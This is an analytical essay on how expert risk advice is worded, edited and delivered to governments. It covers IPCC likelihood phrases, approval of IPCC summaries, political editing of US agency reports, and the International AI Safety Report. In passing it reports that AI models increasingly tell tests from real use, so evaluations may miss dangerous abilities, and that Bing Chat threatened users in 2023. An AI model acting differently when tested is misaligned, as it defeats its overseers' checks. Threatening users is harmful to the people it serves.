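| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median reading, phrase alone | Median reading, number beside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The middle column of readings combines the first two groups, since having the table on call helped only a little. People pulled the phrases towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers in the text, 53% of the best guesses fell outside the IPCC's definitions, and with numbers 41% did. (The results for "unlikely" deserve less weight. To get enough sentences, the researchers had rewritten four of them, including all three that used that word,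 and the new versions were awkward, along the lines of "it is unlikely that storms will not become more intense".)

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later, larger study of almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. Each person read eight IPCC sentences, either with the table of definitions or with the numbers always beside the words. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of readings matched the IPCC's definitions, compared with 40% when readers saw the numbers. Printing the numbers clearly helped, but most readings still did not match.

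The volunteers were members of the public, and ministers with expert staff may do better. If ministers read these phrases as the volunteers did, they would underestimate a risk described as "very likely", taking it to be only moderately likely, and overestimate a small chance of disaster, taking "very unlikely" to mean one in three.

Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that IPCC authors calculate their likelihoods with two different kinds of statistics, and concludes that the likelihood phrases express only how well the evidence fits a claim according to some method. A reader who wants to bet on a figure therefore needs to know how the experts arrived at it.

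### How 15% becomes "very low risk"

*Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), gives British intelligence analysts a Probability Yardstick with seven bands. A "remote chance" is up to about 5%, "highly unlikely" is about 10 to 20%, "unlikely" is about 25 to 35%, and the scale continues up to "almost certain" at 95% and above.

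Suppose a panel puts the chance of a severe harm from a new AI system at 15%. The matching phrase on the yardstick is "highly unlikely", whereas on the IPCC's scale the same 15% would be "unlikely". Both phrases are correct, and both may sound comforting to someone who doesn't have the scale to hand. (The transport minister in the railway example, who turned one in five into "unlikely", could have said "highly unlikely" and still been within the yardstick.)

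Now suppose the writer of the minister's briefing finds "highly unlikely" clumsy and puts "very low risk" instead. The minister takes this to mean a chance of about 2%. The harm would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution costing 5 units would prevent it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is the chance of harm multiplied by 100.

| What the minister reads | Chance the minister has in mind | Expected loss without the precaution | Is a precaution costing 5 worthwhile? |
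| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "15%" | 15% | 15 | Yes |
| "Highly unlikely (about 10–20%)" | 10–20% | 10 to 20 | Yes |
| "Very low risk" | 2% | 2 | No |

The precaution is worth buying whenever the chance is above 5%. At 15%, the minister should buy it even if it would prevent only half of the harm, since it would save 7.5 and cost 5. The briefing has moved the minister's estimate from above 5% to below it. Without anyone arguing for the decision or noticing it, the government now accepts an expected loss of 15 to save 5.

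The 2% is an assumption. The volunteers in Illinois would probably have read "highly unlikely" as well above 15%, and a minister who read it that way would still have bought the precaution. But "very low risk" is not on the yardstick, so nothing ties it to 10–20%. The phrase also blurs how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and a 15% chance of a severe harm is not a low risk in terms of severity.

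Exaggeration changes decisions too, usually about more expensive measures. A ban that costs 40 is not justified at the true probability of 15%, which gives an expected loss of 15. But if an alarmed adviser writes "likely" and the minister takes that to mean 67%, the expected loss appears to be 67 and the ban goes ahead.

### The evidence dilemma

AI experts often cannot supply a figure like the 15%. In nuclear engineering, an analyst can list the ways a reactor might fail, estimate how often each part breaks and combine the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that this works badly for AI because general-purpose systems do so many things in so many settings that nobody can write the list in advance. The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling the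 most serious risks, but the field has no consensus on which methods qualify, and regulators have to rely mostly on descriptions in words.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Capabilities grow fast, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem, which the UN's panel also described, the *evidence dilemma*. Waiting is dangerous, as the panel warned, but a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work. The report, by an independent writing team, makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

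The report separates the risks by the quality of the evidence. It treats the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report's date could still mislead a careful reader. It covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By December 2026, the leading agents often completed software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

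Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities. "We found no sign of danger" is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and advisers should say how hard they looked. In 2025, several developers could not exclude that their new models would help novices to make biological or chemical weapons. As with the committee of ten, "could not exclude" gives no idea of the chance, but the developers still added safeguards when they released the models.

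To be more specific than its predecessor, the 2026 edition adds forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. These additions are useful, but the summary calls it "plausible" that progress will slow, continue or speed up dramatically, and a minister cannot tell from that word which outcome to plan for.

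### Whether to wait for more evidence

Many politicians and researchers want governments to wait for better evidence before acting on AI risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants no new rules until people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence before a government adopts any policy that commits it heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, go further and regard estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI as meaningless, because there are no past cases to check them against.

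Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that the existing evidence is biased towards certain kinds of risk. Companies choose what to publish. When Bing Chat began to threaten users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. Accidents without precedent leave no record until they happen; the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. The companies that regulation would affect also do or fund much of the research.

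Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, for instance by banning a use. *Process* rules govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such process rules.

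Casper and colleagues are persuasive on this point, though not on everything. They compare today's calls for patience to the testimony of a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". But the evidence against smoking was already strong by then, and the evidence for the more extreme AI scenarios is not. The comparison therefore shows that people can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that they are abusing it now. They also call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating it. Their best reply to the complaint that rules would burden developers is that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require.

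The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group also wanted registration and incident reporting, but did not specify what regulators should do about either. Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, but in September 2025 he signed a process regulation bill that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The harder disagreement is about costly substantive rules, and the calculation in the last example helps here. The more a measure costs, the more evidence a government needs before adopting it, so a ban costing 40 would need far better evidence than a safeguard costing 5. If a precaution is worth its cost when the risk is at least 5%, and the experts' estimates run from 10 to 20%, another year of research is unlikely to change the decision, and waiting gains little. If the estimates run from 1 to 30%, research could change the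 decision by showing that the risk is below 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the estimates are worthless. The objection is serious for events without precedent, because a made-up figure can make a guess look like a measurement. But a government that refuses to estimate a risk still takes a position on it. If it declines to spend 5 to prevent a loss of 100, it is acting as though the chance were below 5%. It is better for experts to give a rough figure, and say plainly that it is a judgement, than to leave the figure implicit in what the government does.

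### Drafting rules

The following invented finding keeps what the earlier examples lost.

> We estimate about a 15% chance that, within two years, this model will contribute to a cyberattack that closes a major hospital for a week (range 10–20%, "highly unlikely" on the government's scale). Our confidence is low because we tested the model for only three weeks, and only against simulated networks. If real hospitals are less well defended than our simulation, the chance could be above 30%. Two of our ten members put it at 35% because they expect criminals to combine the model with tools we did not test. We will review this estimate in six months.

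The number comes first and the phrase stays in brackets with its range, so someone who shortens the sentence will probably cut the phrase and keep the figure. Analysts should explain any phrase that isn't on the scale, as PHIA's standards already require. Words such as "might" and "cannot be excluded" should not stand alone, because they are true at almost any probability. The event should also be specific. Budescu and colleagues point out that two readers can disagree about "a large abrupt change" because they understand "large" differently, and "severe harm" has the same problem.

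Advisers should state likelihood and confidence separately, a distinction PHIA also makes. The 15% is the panel's estimate of the chance, and "low" describes how well supported that estimate is. Advisers should also explain why confidence is low and what would raise it.

A caveat should say in which direction the finding could be wrong and by how much, in the same paragraph or table as the main figure. If advisers leave something out of their total because they cannot estimate it, they should give a rough range for it, as the IPCC did in 2021, or call the total a lower bound. Ministers may still drop the caveat, as happened with British advice on BSE ("mad cow disease"), but the omission is easier to prove if the caveat included a number.

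To preserve dissent, the chair should collect each member's estimate in writing before the discussion starts, since members who hear a senior colleague's figure first may drift towards it. The text should report how many members disagree, by how much and why. The reasons matter more than the headcount because they let the minister's staff check whether criminals do combine such tools. The chair should file the first estimates with the drafts and, if members lower them before the final text, record what evidence changed their minds.

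## Deciding who may change the text

Once advisers have agreed on a draft, someone else usually has to approve it before publication. Approval procedures differ mainly in what happens when the authors reject a change. Governments and authors negotiate every sentence of the IPCC's summaries until nobody objects. Inside a single government, officials who outrank the authors may edit the draft themselves. Reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*, including government-nominated experts, can only comment, and the writers decide what to change.

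### Approval line by line

The IPCC works through three groups, on the physical science of climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Each writes a report of more than 1,000 pages, which few ministers read. Ministers and journalists rely on the report's Summary for Policymakers, about 30 pages long, so governments fight over the summary. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* and Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* describe the steps by which it is approved.

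1. Governments approve an outline before anyone writes the report. Some have tried to keep out terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage.
2. The authors write the full report by themselves. Experts and governments comment on the drafts, and governments also send written comments on the draft summary.
3. The authors revise the summary. They check whether they can defend each statement and whether it crosses some government's red line.
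4. Delegates from about 100 governments meet for about a week. The chair projects the summary on a screen and takes it sentence by sentence, with the authors of that part on the podium. Delegates propose changes, and the authors judge whether each one fits the full report.
5. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they meet the authors in a *huddle*, often in a corridor. If many are, the chair sets up a *contact group*, which a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country run together.
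6. If that fails too, a footnote or the minutes can record the disagreement, or the governments can agree to delete the passage.
7. The governments accept the full report as a whole, without negotiating its wording.

The authors' power comes from the rule that the summary must agree with the full report. The IPCC (2024) gives this as the reason for having them present, and De Pryck observes that the organisation would be severely criticised if it changed a statement without their consent. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia wanted to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming (a chance above 90% on the IPCC's scale), for instance by deleting "very", but the wording stayed the same.

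Authors also have less formal ways to resist. The philosopher John Broome recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice in 2014, and became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote as objecting.

But the authors' veto only lets them refuse a sentence that contradicts the full report. They cannot insist on keeping one that agrees with it, because the summary also needs the governments' consent. The procedure should therefore let few false statements into a summary, but a reader cannot tell from the summary which true ones governments removed. Authors will also have left some out before the session began, since De Pryck notes that the search for red lines can lead them to censor themselves.

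Some governments use their power to change the text more than others. Hughes counted who spoke in the sessions that approved the three IPCC summaries of 2021 and 2022. About 30 governments took part regularly, and the EU with its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. Most countries that have attended the sessions on the IPCC's overall synthesis report sent one delegate on average, and one person cannot be in a contact group and the main hall at the same time.

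### The missing figures of Berlin

In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on limiting climate change. The draft included figures showing the emissions of four groups of countries, sorted by income. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that these figures showed the most industrialised countries had contributed most to climate change since the industrial revolution. They also showed that those countries' emissions had recently begun to flatten, while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly.

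Each of these facts was awkward for some governments. They were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement of 2015, and the UN climate talks recognised only developed and developing countries. Four income groups would have separated fast-growing economies such as China from the poor countries in the same category. The IPCC removed most names from the written comments it published, but Hughes could usually infer which side a comment came from. Some commenters whose remarks fit the rich countries' position asked for more about Asian coal and for the deletion of a statement that emissions per person were markedly higher in rich countries. Commenters on the other side asked for more about historical responsibility.

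A contact group discussed the income groups for three days without agreement, and the governments then deleted the material. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) count three deleted figures and ten deleted figure panels. Hughes, following a report of the session, counts four figures. The governments also cut a section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233.

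Participants still disagree about what happened. The economist Robert Stavins, a lead author on the cooperation chapter, wrote that governments had insisted on changes for purely political reasons and had considered any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions unacceptable. David Victor, an international relations specialist and also an author, complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had spent years establishing. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the session, told the Associated Press (2014) that governments feared the figures could be used to hold them responsible for emissions. But he denied that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he would have liked wider agreement, particularly on how past climate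 policies had worked, but considered the summary firmly based on the science. Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors wanted to keep the approval procedure because they thought it distinguished the IPCC from the many other producers of technical reports.

The objecting governments had a scientific argument too. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) quotes the Saudi delegate, who said that grouping countries by income distorts comparisons of emissions when some countries move between groups over time and others do not. Ten countries, including India, Malaysia and the Maldives, supported the statement. The argument has some merit. If researchers sort countries by their income at the end of a period, the middle groups will include the countries that industrialised fastest, so the choice of groups will partly explain why emissions in those groups rose quickly.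 A caveat or results for another grouping could have answered this. The deleted figures also grouped countries by region, which Saudi Arabia had called normal IPCC practice, so the income argument cannot explain the whole deletion.

The material stayed in the full report, and several authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. But ministers and journalists read the summary, so the deletion in effect withheld the material from them.

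A politically contentious finding can also survive the procedure. In Stockholm seven months earlier, the scientists presenting the physical science report proposed a statement that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed *carbon budget* for any temperature limit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it, and it was among the most controversial parts of that summary, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea spread. The scientists had heard rumours of the resistance and prepared their support for the text accordingly, and the governments eventually approved it. The outcome may have differed from Berlin's partly because a carbon budget does not assign emissions to particular countries, whereas the income figures came close to doing so.

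### Counting the changes

Mach and colleagues compared the draft that governments received with the final text for all eight summaries of the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. Deletions were rare in six of them, with a ratio of words deleted to words added between 0.07 and 0.17. The ratio was 0.33 for Berlin and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change, and the team cites other accounts that describe both sessions as unusually tense.

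Sensitive passages usually grew longer. In the physical science summary, the text on an apparent pause in global warming, which had been in the news, grew by 137%, and the text on cumulative emissions grew by 90%. Governments deleted material mainly where they failed to agree. After long discussion, they approved a box in the summary on effects about the climate treaty's objective, which is to avoid dangerous interference with the climate, but they removed a similar box from the 2014 synthesis report. Mach and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how the chairs ran the sessions.

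Governments approved that last summary in Yokohama in March 2014, and the team classified all 886 changes to it by purpose. The authors made 598 of them before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during it. Changes made in the session were more often about policy relevance (15% of the purposes recorded, against 6% beforehand) and less often about scientific rigour (10% against 18%). Only 34 of the 288 concerned how strongly a finding was qualified. Softening would show up most directly in this category, but the label doesn't show whether the wording became weaker or stronger.

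These are the best available numbers on the procedure, but insiders produced them. Chris Field, who co-wrote the study, had co-chaired the working group whose summary the team classified, and the team relied on its own knowledge of the reasons for each change. Field told Inside Climate News, in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, that the approval process was "a little jewel". The word counts do not depend on the team's judgement, but they cannot show whether a longer sentence is vaguer. In the 2022 session on limiting climate change, Saudi Arabia asked seven times to add the word "unabated" to statements about cutting emissions, which would have exempted fossil fuels whose carbon is captured. That summary grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use.

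### Editing inside one government

Most advice goes through a less visible procedure. In the United States, scientists at an agency write a draft and their superiors review it. If the subject matters outside the agency, other departments and White House offices also send edits. The agency decides which edits to accept, but the president can dismiss its leaders. The agency then publishes the text under its own name, and readers cannot see who changed what.

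It is useful for officials to read drafts because they find unclear passages, legal mistakes and information that should stay secret, and they know what a minister will misunderstand. But it is a problem if they rewrite findings that are then published under the scientists' names.

Philip Cooney was chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality under President George W. Bush. He was a lawyer without scientific training who had worked against limits on greenhouse gases for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. In June 2005 Andrew Revkin of *The New York Times* described drafts of government climate reports that Cooney had edited by hand. Rick Piltz, who had resigned from the government's climate research programme, had disclosed them. Scientists had written that it was difficult to attribute ecological changes to climate change, and Cooney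 inserted "extremely" before "difficult". He also crossed out a paragraph on the expected shrinking of glaciers and snowpack, noting in the margin that it was speculative. He resigned within days of the article and took a job at ExxonMobil.

The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform investigated and published its findings in December 2007. In the strategic plan for federal climate research alone, it counted at least 294 edits by Cooney and his staff that weakened the science. It classed 181 of them as exaggerating or stressing uncertainty and 113 as playing down the human role in global warming.

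Cooney had told the committee in March 2007 that this was an ordinary review, and that he had relied on a 2001 National Research Council report, which did list many uncertainties. Almost any one of his edits could pass for scientific caution, so the case against him rests on their number and direction. But the committee, which had a Democratic majority, counted the edits it objected to. Unlike Mach and colleagues, it gave no total for all the changes in the document, so we cannot tell from its figures whether some edits went the other way.

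The Environmental Protection Agency's handling of a 2003 report is stronger evidence. The White House had edited the climate section of the agency's report on the state of the environment, and agency staff warned in an internal memo that the new text no longer represented the scientific consensus. The agency published the report without the section. The governments in Berlin also deleted material, but it remained in the full report, so anyone could compare that with the summary, whereas readers of the agency's report had nothing to compare it with.

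In 2020 political appointees in the Department of Health and Human Services began to demand a say in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes its findings on outbreaks. By custom, career scientists decide what goes into it. The demands came from Michael Caputo, the department's head of public affairs, and his scientific adviser Paul Alexander. In an email of 8 August, which *Politico* reported the following month, Alexander accused the CDC of writing reports to hurt President Trump. He wanted to approve each report before it appeared and to have the CDC alter reports on children that it had already published.

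The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which also had a Democratic majority, reported in December 2020 that appointees had tried to alter or block at least 13 of the CDC's reports over about four months. Its final count, in October 2022, was close to 20. Some attempts had an effect. For example, the department delayed a report on prescriptions of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted as a treatment, until September 2020.

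Many of the other demands failed, however. The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, said he had told his staff to ignore Alexander's email, and he testified that the journal's scientific integrity had not suffered. But Charlotte Kent, the journal's editor-in-chief, told investigators that she had been told to delete the email and understood that the order came from Redfield. Both accounts can be true. The staff may have been right to ignore the demand, but deleting the email would have removed the evidence of it.

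The CDC's journal had an editor and a tradition of independence that its staff could defend when the appointees arrived. The agencies that received Cooney's edits had no such protection, and his changes went into published documents. In both cases the public learned of the editing only because somebody leaked a document or Congress forced its release. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both belong to government departments, so their published findings could be edited in the same way, and outsiders might not know.

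### Comment without a veto

The British government chose different rules for the *International AI Safety Report*, which it commissioned from Yoshua Bengio after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A team of more than 30 people writes it, and outside specialists review early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, to senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, and to civil society groups and companies. Companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

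The writers take up comments where they think it appropriate. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the writers "had full discretion" over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility. According to the UK government's page on the procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the text can note dissenting views if experts continue to disagree. Under a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any single writer or any government that supported it, so a government can support the project without agreeing to any of its text.

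Governments can still influence such a report, though less directly. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute make up part of its secretariat. The writers also have a reason to keep governments on the panel, which could lead them to soften the text before any government objects. No published evidence shows that this has happened, but comparing the drafts, as Mach and colleagues did, would be the way to check.

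The choice of subjects is open to the same doubt. The 2026 edition deals only with risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, to complement broader assessments such as that of the UN's AI panel. That is a sensible division of labour, but the British and American governments had both moved away from the subject of bias in 2025, and an outsider cannot tell whether this made it easier to drop.

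The writers kept control of the text but not of how politicians responded to it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris the next month. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). A commentary in The Straits Times reported that talk of risk and governance had moved to side rooms, mainly because of American pressure. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration (Tech.co, *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*). Britain, which had paid for the scientific report, later said that the declaration was too vague on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

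The United States declined to back the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out on 3 February 2026 and said the Americans had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The 2025 edition had named the US Commerce Department. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim report from November, still counted 30 countries on the panel. The February report lists 29, including China and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. The department did not explain its decision. It may have disliked the content, or the administration may have wanted fewer international commitments, since it was leaving several other international bodies.

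The writers removed no text when the United States refused to sign the report. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have held up approval until they deleted whatever it objected to.

The next summit took place in New Delhi later that February. Its Indian hosts called it the AI *Impact* Summit, and the title of the Paris meeting had already dropped the word "safety". Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in a foreword that the report would be showcased in New Delhi, and introduced it as a way to build trust and help people adopt AI. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to connect safety with inclusion and fair access to computing power. Neither minister changed the findings, and nothing they wrote was improper. But someone who read only the forewords would think the report was about economic opportunity and development, when most of it is about cyberattacks,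 biological weapons, loss of human control and other dangers.

Some researchers think the report's writers should not try to produce consensus at all. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) calls the report the best available synthesis of evidence on AI, and argues that it should keep to synthesis and report any agreement scientists reach through a separate process. Bommasani, who is one of the report's writers, proposes that NeurIPS, the largest conference on AI research, run that process. His argument separates agreement among scientists from the consent of governments, whereas the IPCC's procedure combines them.

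### Whether a veto buys commitment

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually concede that governments sometimes weaken a text, but they argue that approval also commits governments to it, because a minister cannot easily dismiss a document that the ministry's own delegates approved. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit that all governments had approved the panel's latest assessment and so had "full ownership" of its contents.

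| | Line-by-line approval (IPCC) | Editing by officials (US agencies) | Comment without a veto (*International AI Safety Report*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who asks for changes | Any member government, usually in front of the others | Officials and political appointees, out of public view | Nominated experts, other researchers, companies, civil society groups |
| Can authors refuse a false sentence? | Yes | Only if their superiors support them | Yes |
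| Can authors keep a true sentence? | Not if governments insist on deleting it | Only if their superiors support them | Yes |
| How a change becomes visible | Comparison of drafts, published comments, reports of the session | Leaks and congressional investigations | Comparison of drafts, if the writers release them |
| What a hostile government can do | Have the passage deleted, or record a reservation | Rewrite the passage | Ignore the report or withdraw support |

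American climate policy is a hard test of the argument. The United States helped approve IPCC summaries for three decades, but when its politics changed, this did not commit it to following the advice or even to staying in the IPCC. In October 2018 it joined the other governments in approving the summary on global warming of 1.5°C, but asked for the minutes to state that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

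Saudi Arabia has long been one of the most active governments in the sessions, and in Berlin it got the income figures deleted from the summary. Even after winning that change, it declared that it did not consider itself bound by the income groups in the full report.

A delegate's approval also doesn't guarantee that politicians at home know what the summary says. A 2025 study, *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, found that British MPs thought emissions could peak later than the IPCC's scenarios require. This is weaker evidence against the argument, since the MPs had not taken part in approving the summary and most had probably never seen it.

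Approval also leaves a record that other people can use. Campaigners have cited approved summaries in court cases against governments, and bodies that assess biodiversity and the environment have copied the IPCC's method, presumably because their member states value it. When the United States wanted to distance itself in 2018, it had to do so in writing, in front of other governments. In 2026 it could distance itself from the AI report by leaving its name off. Giving governments a veto therefore seems to get them to admit publicly that a finding is sound, which is harder to take back than silence. It does not commit them to act on the finding, and a new government can repudiate the admission if it is willing to bear some embarrassment.

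Getting governments' consent also takes time. At the end of 2025 the IPCC's members again failed to agree on a timetable for their next reports, partly because some governments wanted longer to review the texts before approving them (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Climate assessments come out about every six years and can remain useful despite some delay. AI capabilities change so quickly that a summary might be out of date before 100 governments had agreed on it, which would worsen the evidence dilemma.

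For AI, a government veto over the text currently seems to have large drawbacks and uncertain benefits. This could change if governments began to negotiate a treaty on advanced AI. Agreement on the facts would be more useful to the negotiators, and a figure comparing the risks from different countries' companies would be as unwelcome as the income groups were in Berlin.

A compromise would let the writers keep their text and let any government attach a short objection with its name and reasons. The IPCC's rules already allow objections in a footnote, but governments dislike being named in one, and the Saudi retreat in Madrid suggests that this prospect can be enough to make a government drop a weak objection. A government with a good argument, such as the one about income groups, could put it beside the finding.

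Advisers inside a government can rarely get a rule like this, but they can ask for a more limited one before they start. Officials would submit every proposed change to a finding in writing, with their name and a reason. The authors would record which changes they accepted and why, and the agency would keep the drafts. A reviewer who wanted to add "extremely" to a sentence would then have to cite evidence for it.

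## Delivering the advice in private or in public

Advisers can give their final text to the principal alone, publish it, or do one and then the other. The principal often makes this choice, sometimes after seeing what the advisers wrote.

Private delivery lets advisers be blunt. A scientist can tell a minister that a policy is failing without giving the opposition a headline, and can suggest an idea and later drop it. But nobody else can catch an adviser who exaggerates, or a minister who ignores or misquotes the advice, and advisers who want to be invited back may start telling ministers what they want to hear. Publishing the advice lets other experts check it and makes it hard to suppress. It also gives advisers a reason to soften the text beforehand, and a minister who fears embarrassment may stop asking for advice.

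### When the adviser and the minister want different things

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models private advice. In the model, an adviser knows how serious a danger is and a minister does not. The adviser sends a message that costs nothing and that the minister cannot check, which economists call *cheap talk*. The minister then decides how strict to be.

Let *t* be the seriousness of the danger, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as it could be). Before hearing the advice, the minister thinks every value of *t* is equally likely. Let *a* be the strictness of the rules on the same scale. The minister wants *a* to equal *t* and loses (*a* − *t*)² if it doesn't. The adviser wants *a* to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is how much more cautious the adviser is, and loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)² if it doesn't. If *b* is 0.1 and the danger is 0.4, the minister wants rules of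 0.4 and the adviser wants rules of 0.5.

The minister cannot trust an exact figure from the adviser. If the minister believed every figure, an adviser who estimated the danger at 0.4 would report 0.5 to get their preferred rules. A minister who knew this would subtract 0.1, the adviser would then add 0.2, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

A rougher message can survive. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with a border at some value *c*. A minister who hears "low" knows that the danger lies between 0 and *c*, and does best by choosing the middle of that range, *c*/2. After "high" the best choice is (1 + *c*)/2. An adviser who sees a danger of exactly *c* must have no preference between the two words, since otherwise advisers just to one side of the border would use the wrong one. This adviser wants *c* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the minister's two choices:

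*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = (1 + 2*c*)/4

Multiplying by 4 and collecting terms gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*. With *b* at 0.1, the border is 0.3.

"Low" then leads to rules of 0.15 and "high" to rules of 0.65. An adviser who sees a danger of 0.3 wants rules of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either outcome. An adviser who sees 0.2 wants 0.3 and does better by saying "low". One who sees 0.35 wants 0.45 and does better by saying "high". No adviser gains by lying, so the minister can believe both words.

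No third word is possible at this value of *b*. The same reasoning makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it, so the second would be 0.4 longer than the first and the third 0.8 longer. These extra lengths alone add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole scale. At *b* = 0.25 the border falls to 0, so the adviser would say "high" whatever the truth, and the minister would ignore the advice and choose 0.5.

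| How much stricter the adviser wants to be (*b*) | Most words the minister can believe | Minister's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (the advice is useless) | 0.083 |

The adviser is also worse off. At *b* = 0.1, the adviser's average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if the minister knew the exact truth. Advisers who can build a reputation for exact reporting therefore do better even by their own standards.

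The border also shows which messages to trust. A cautious adviser says "low" only for a narrow range of risks, because that message goes against what the adviser wants, while "high" covers more than two thirds of the scale. If the adviser leans as far the other way, perhaps through ties to the industry, the border moves to 0.7 and warnings become the more precise messages.

Real advisers seldom know the danger exactly, and ministers seldom know how far their advisers' aims differ from their own. Still, the model helps explain why privacy alone does not produce candour. It also suggests that advice can be vague even when the adviser is not timid, because two people with different aims may have no more precise language that both can rely on.

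### Results that the minister can check

A test result differs from cheap talk if the minister's staff can rerun the test, because the adviser can then hide a result but not invent one. Grossman and Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers how much this difference matters.

Suppose the cautious adviser shows the minister only results above 0.5. A minister who sees nothing infers that the result was between 0 and 0.5, and sets the rules at 0.25. An adviser with a result of 0.4 wants rules of 0.5, so showing the result and getting rules of 0.4 is better than staying silent. The minister then takes silence to mean a result below 0.4 and sets the rules at 0.2, which gives an adviser with a result of 0.3 a reason to show it too. This continues until the adviser shows every result, however far apart the adviser's and minister's aims are.

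The argument depends on the minister knowing that a result exists. If the adviser may not have run the test, the minister can infer little from the adviser's silence. Similarly, if a government publishes nothing about any model, the public can infer nothing from its silence about a particular one.

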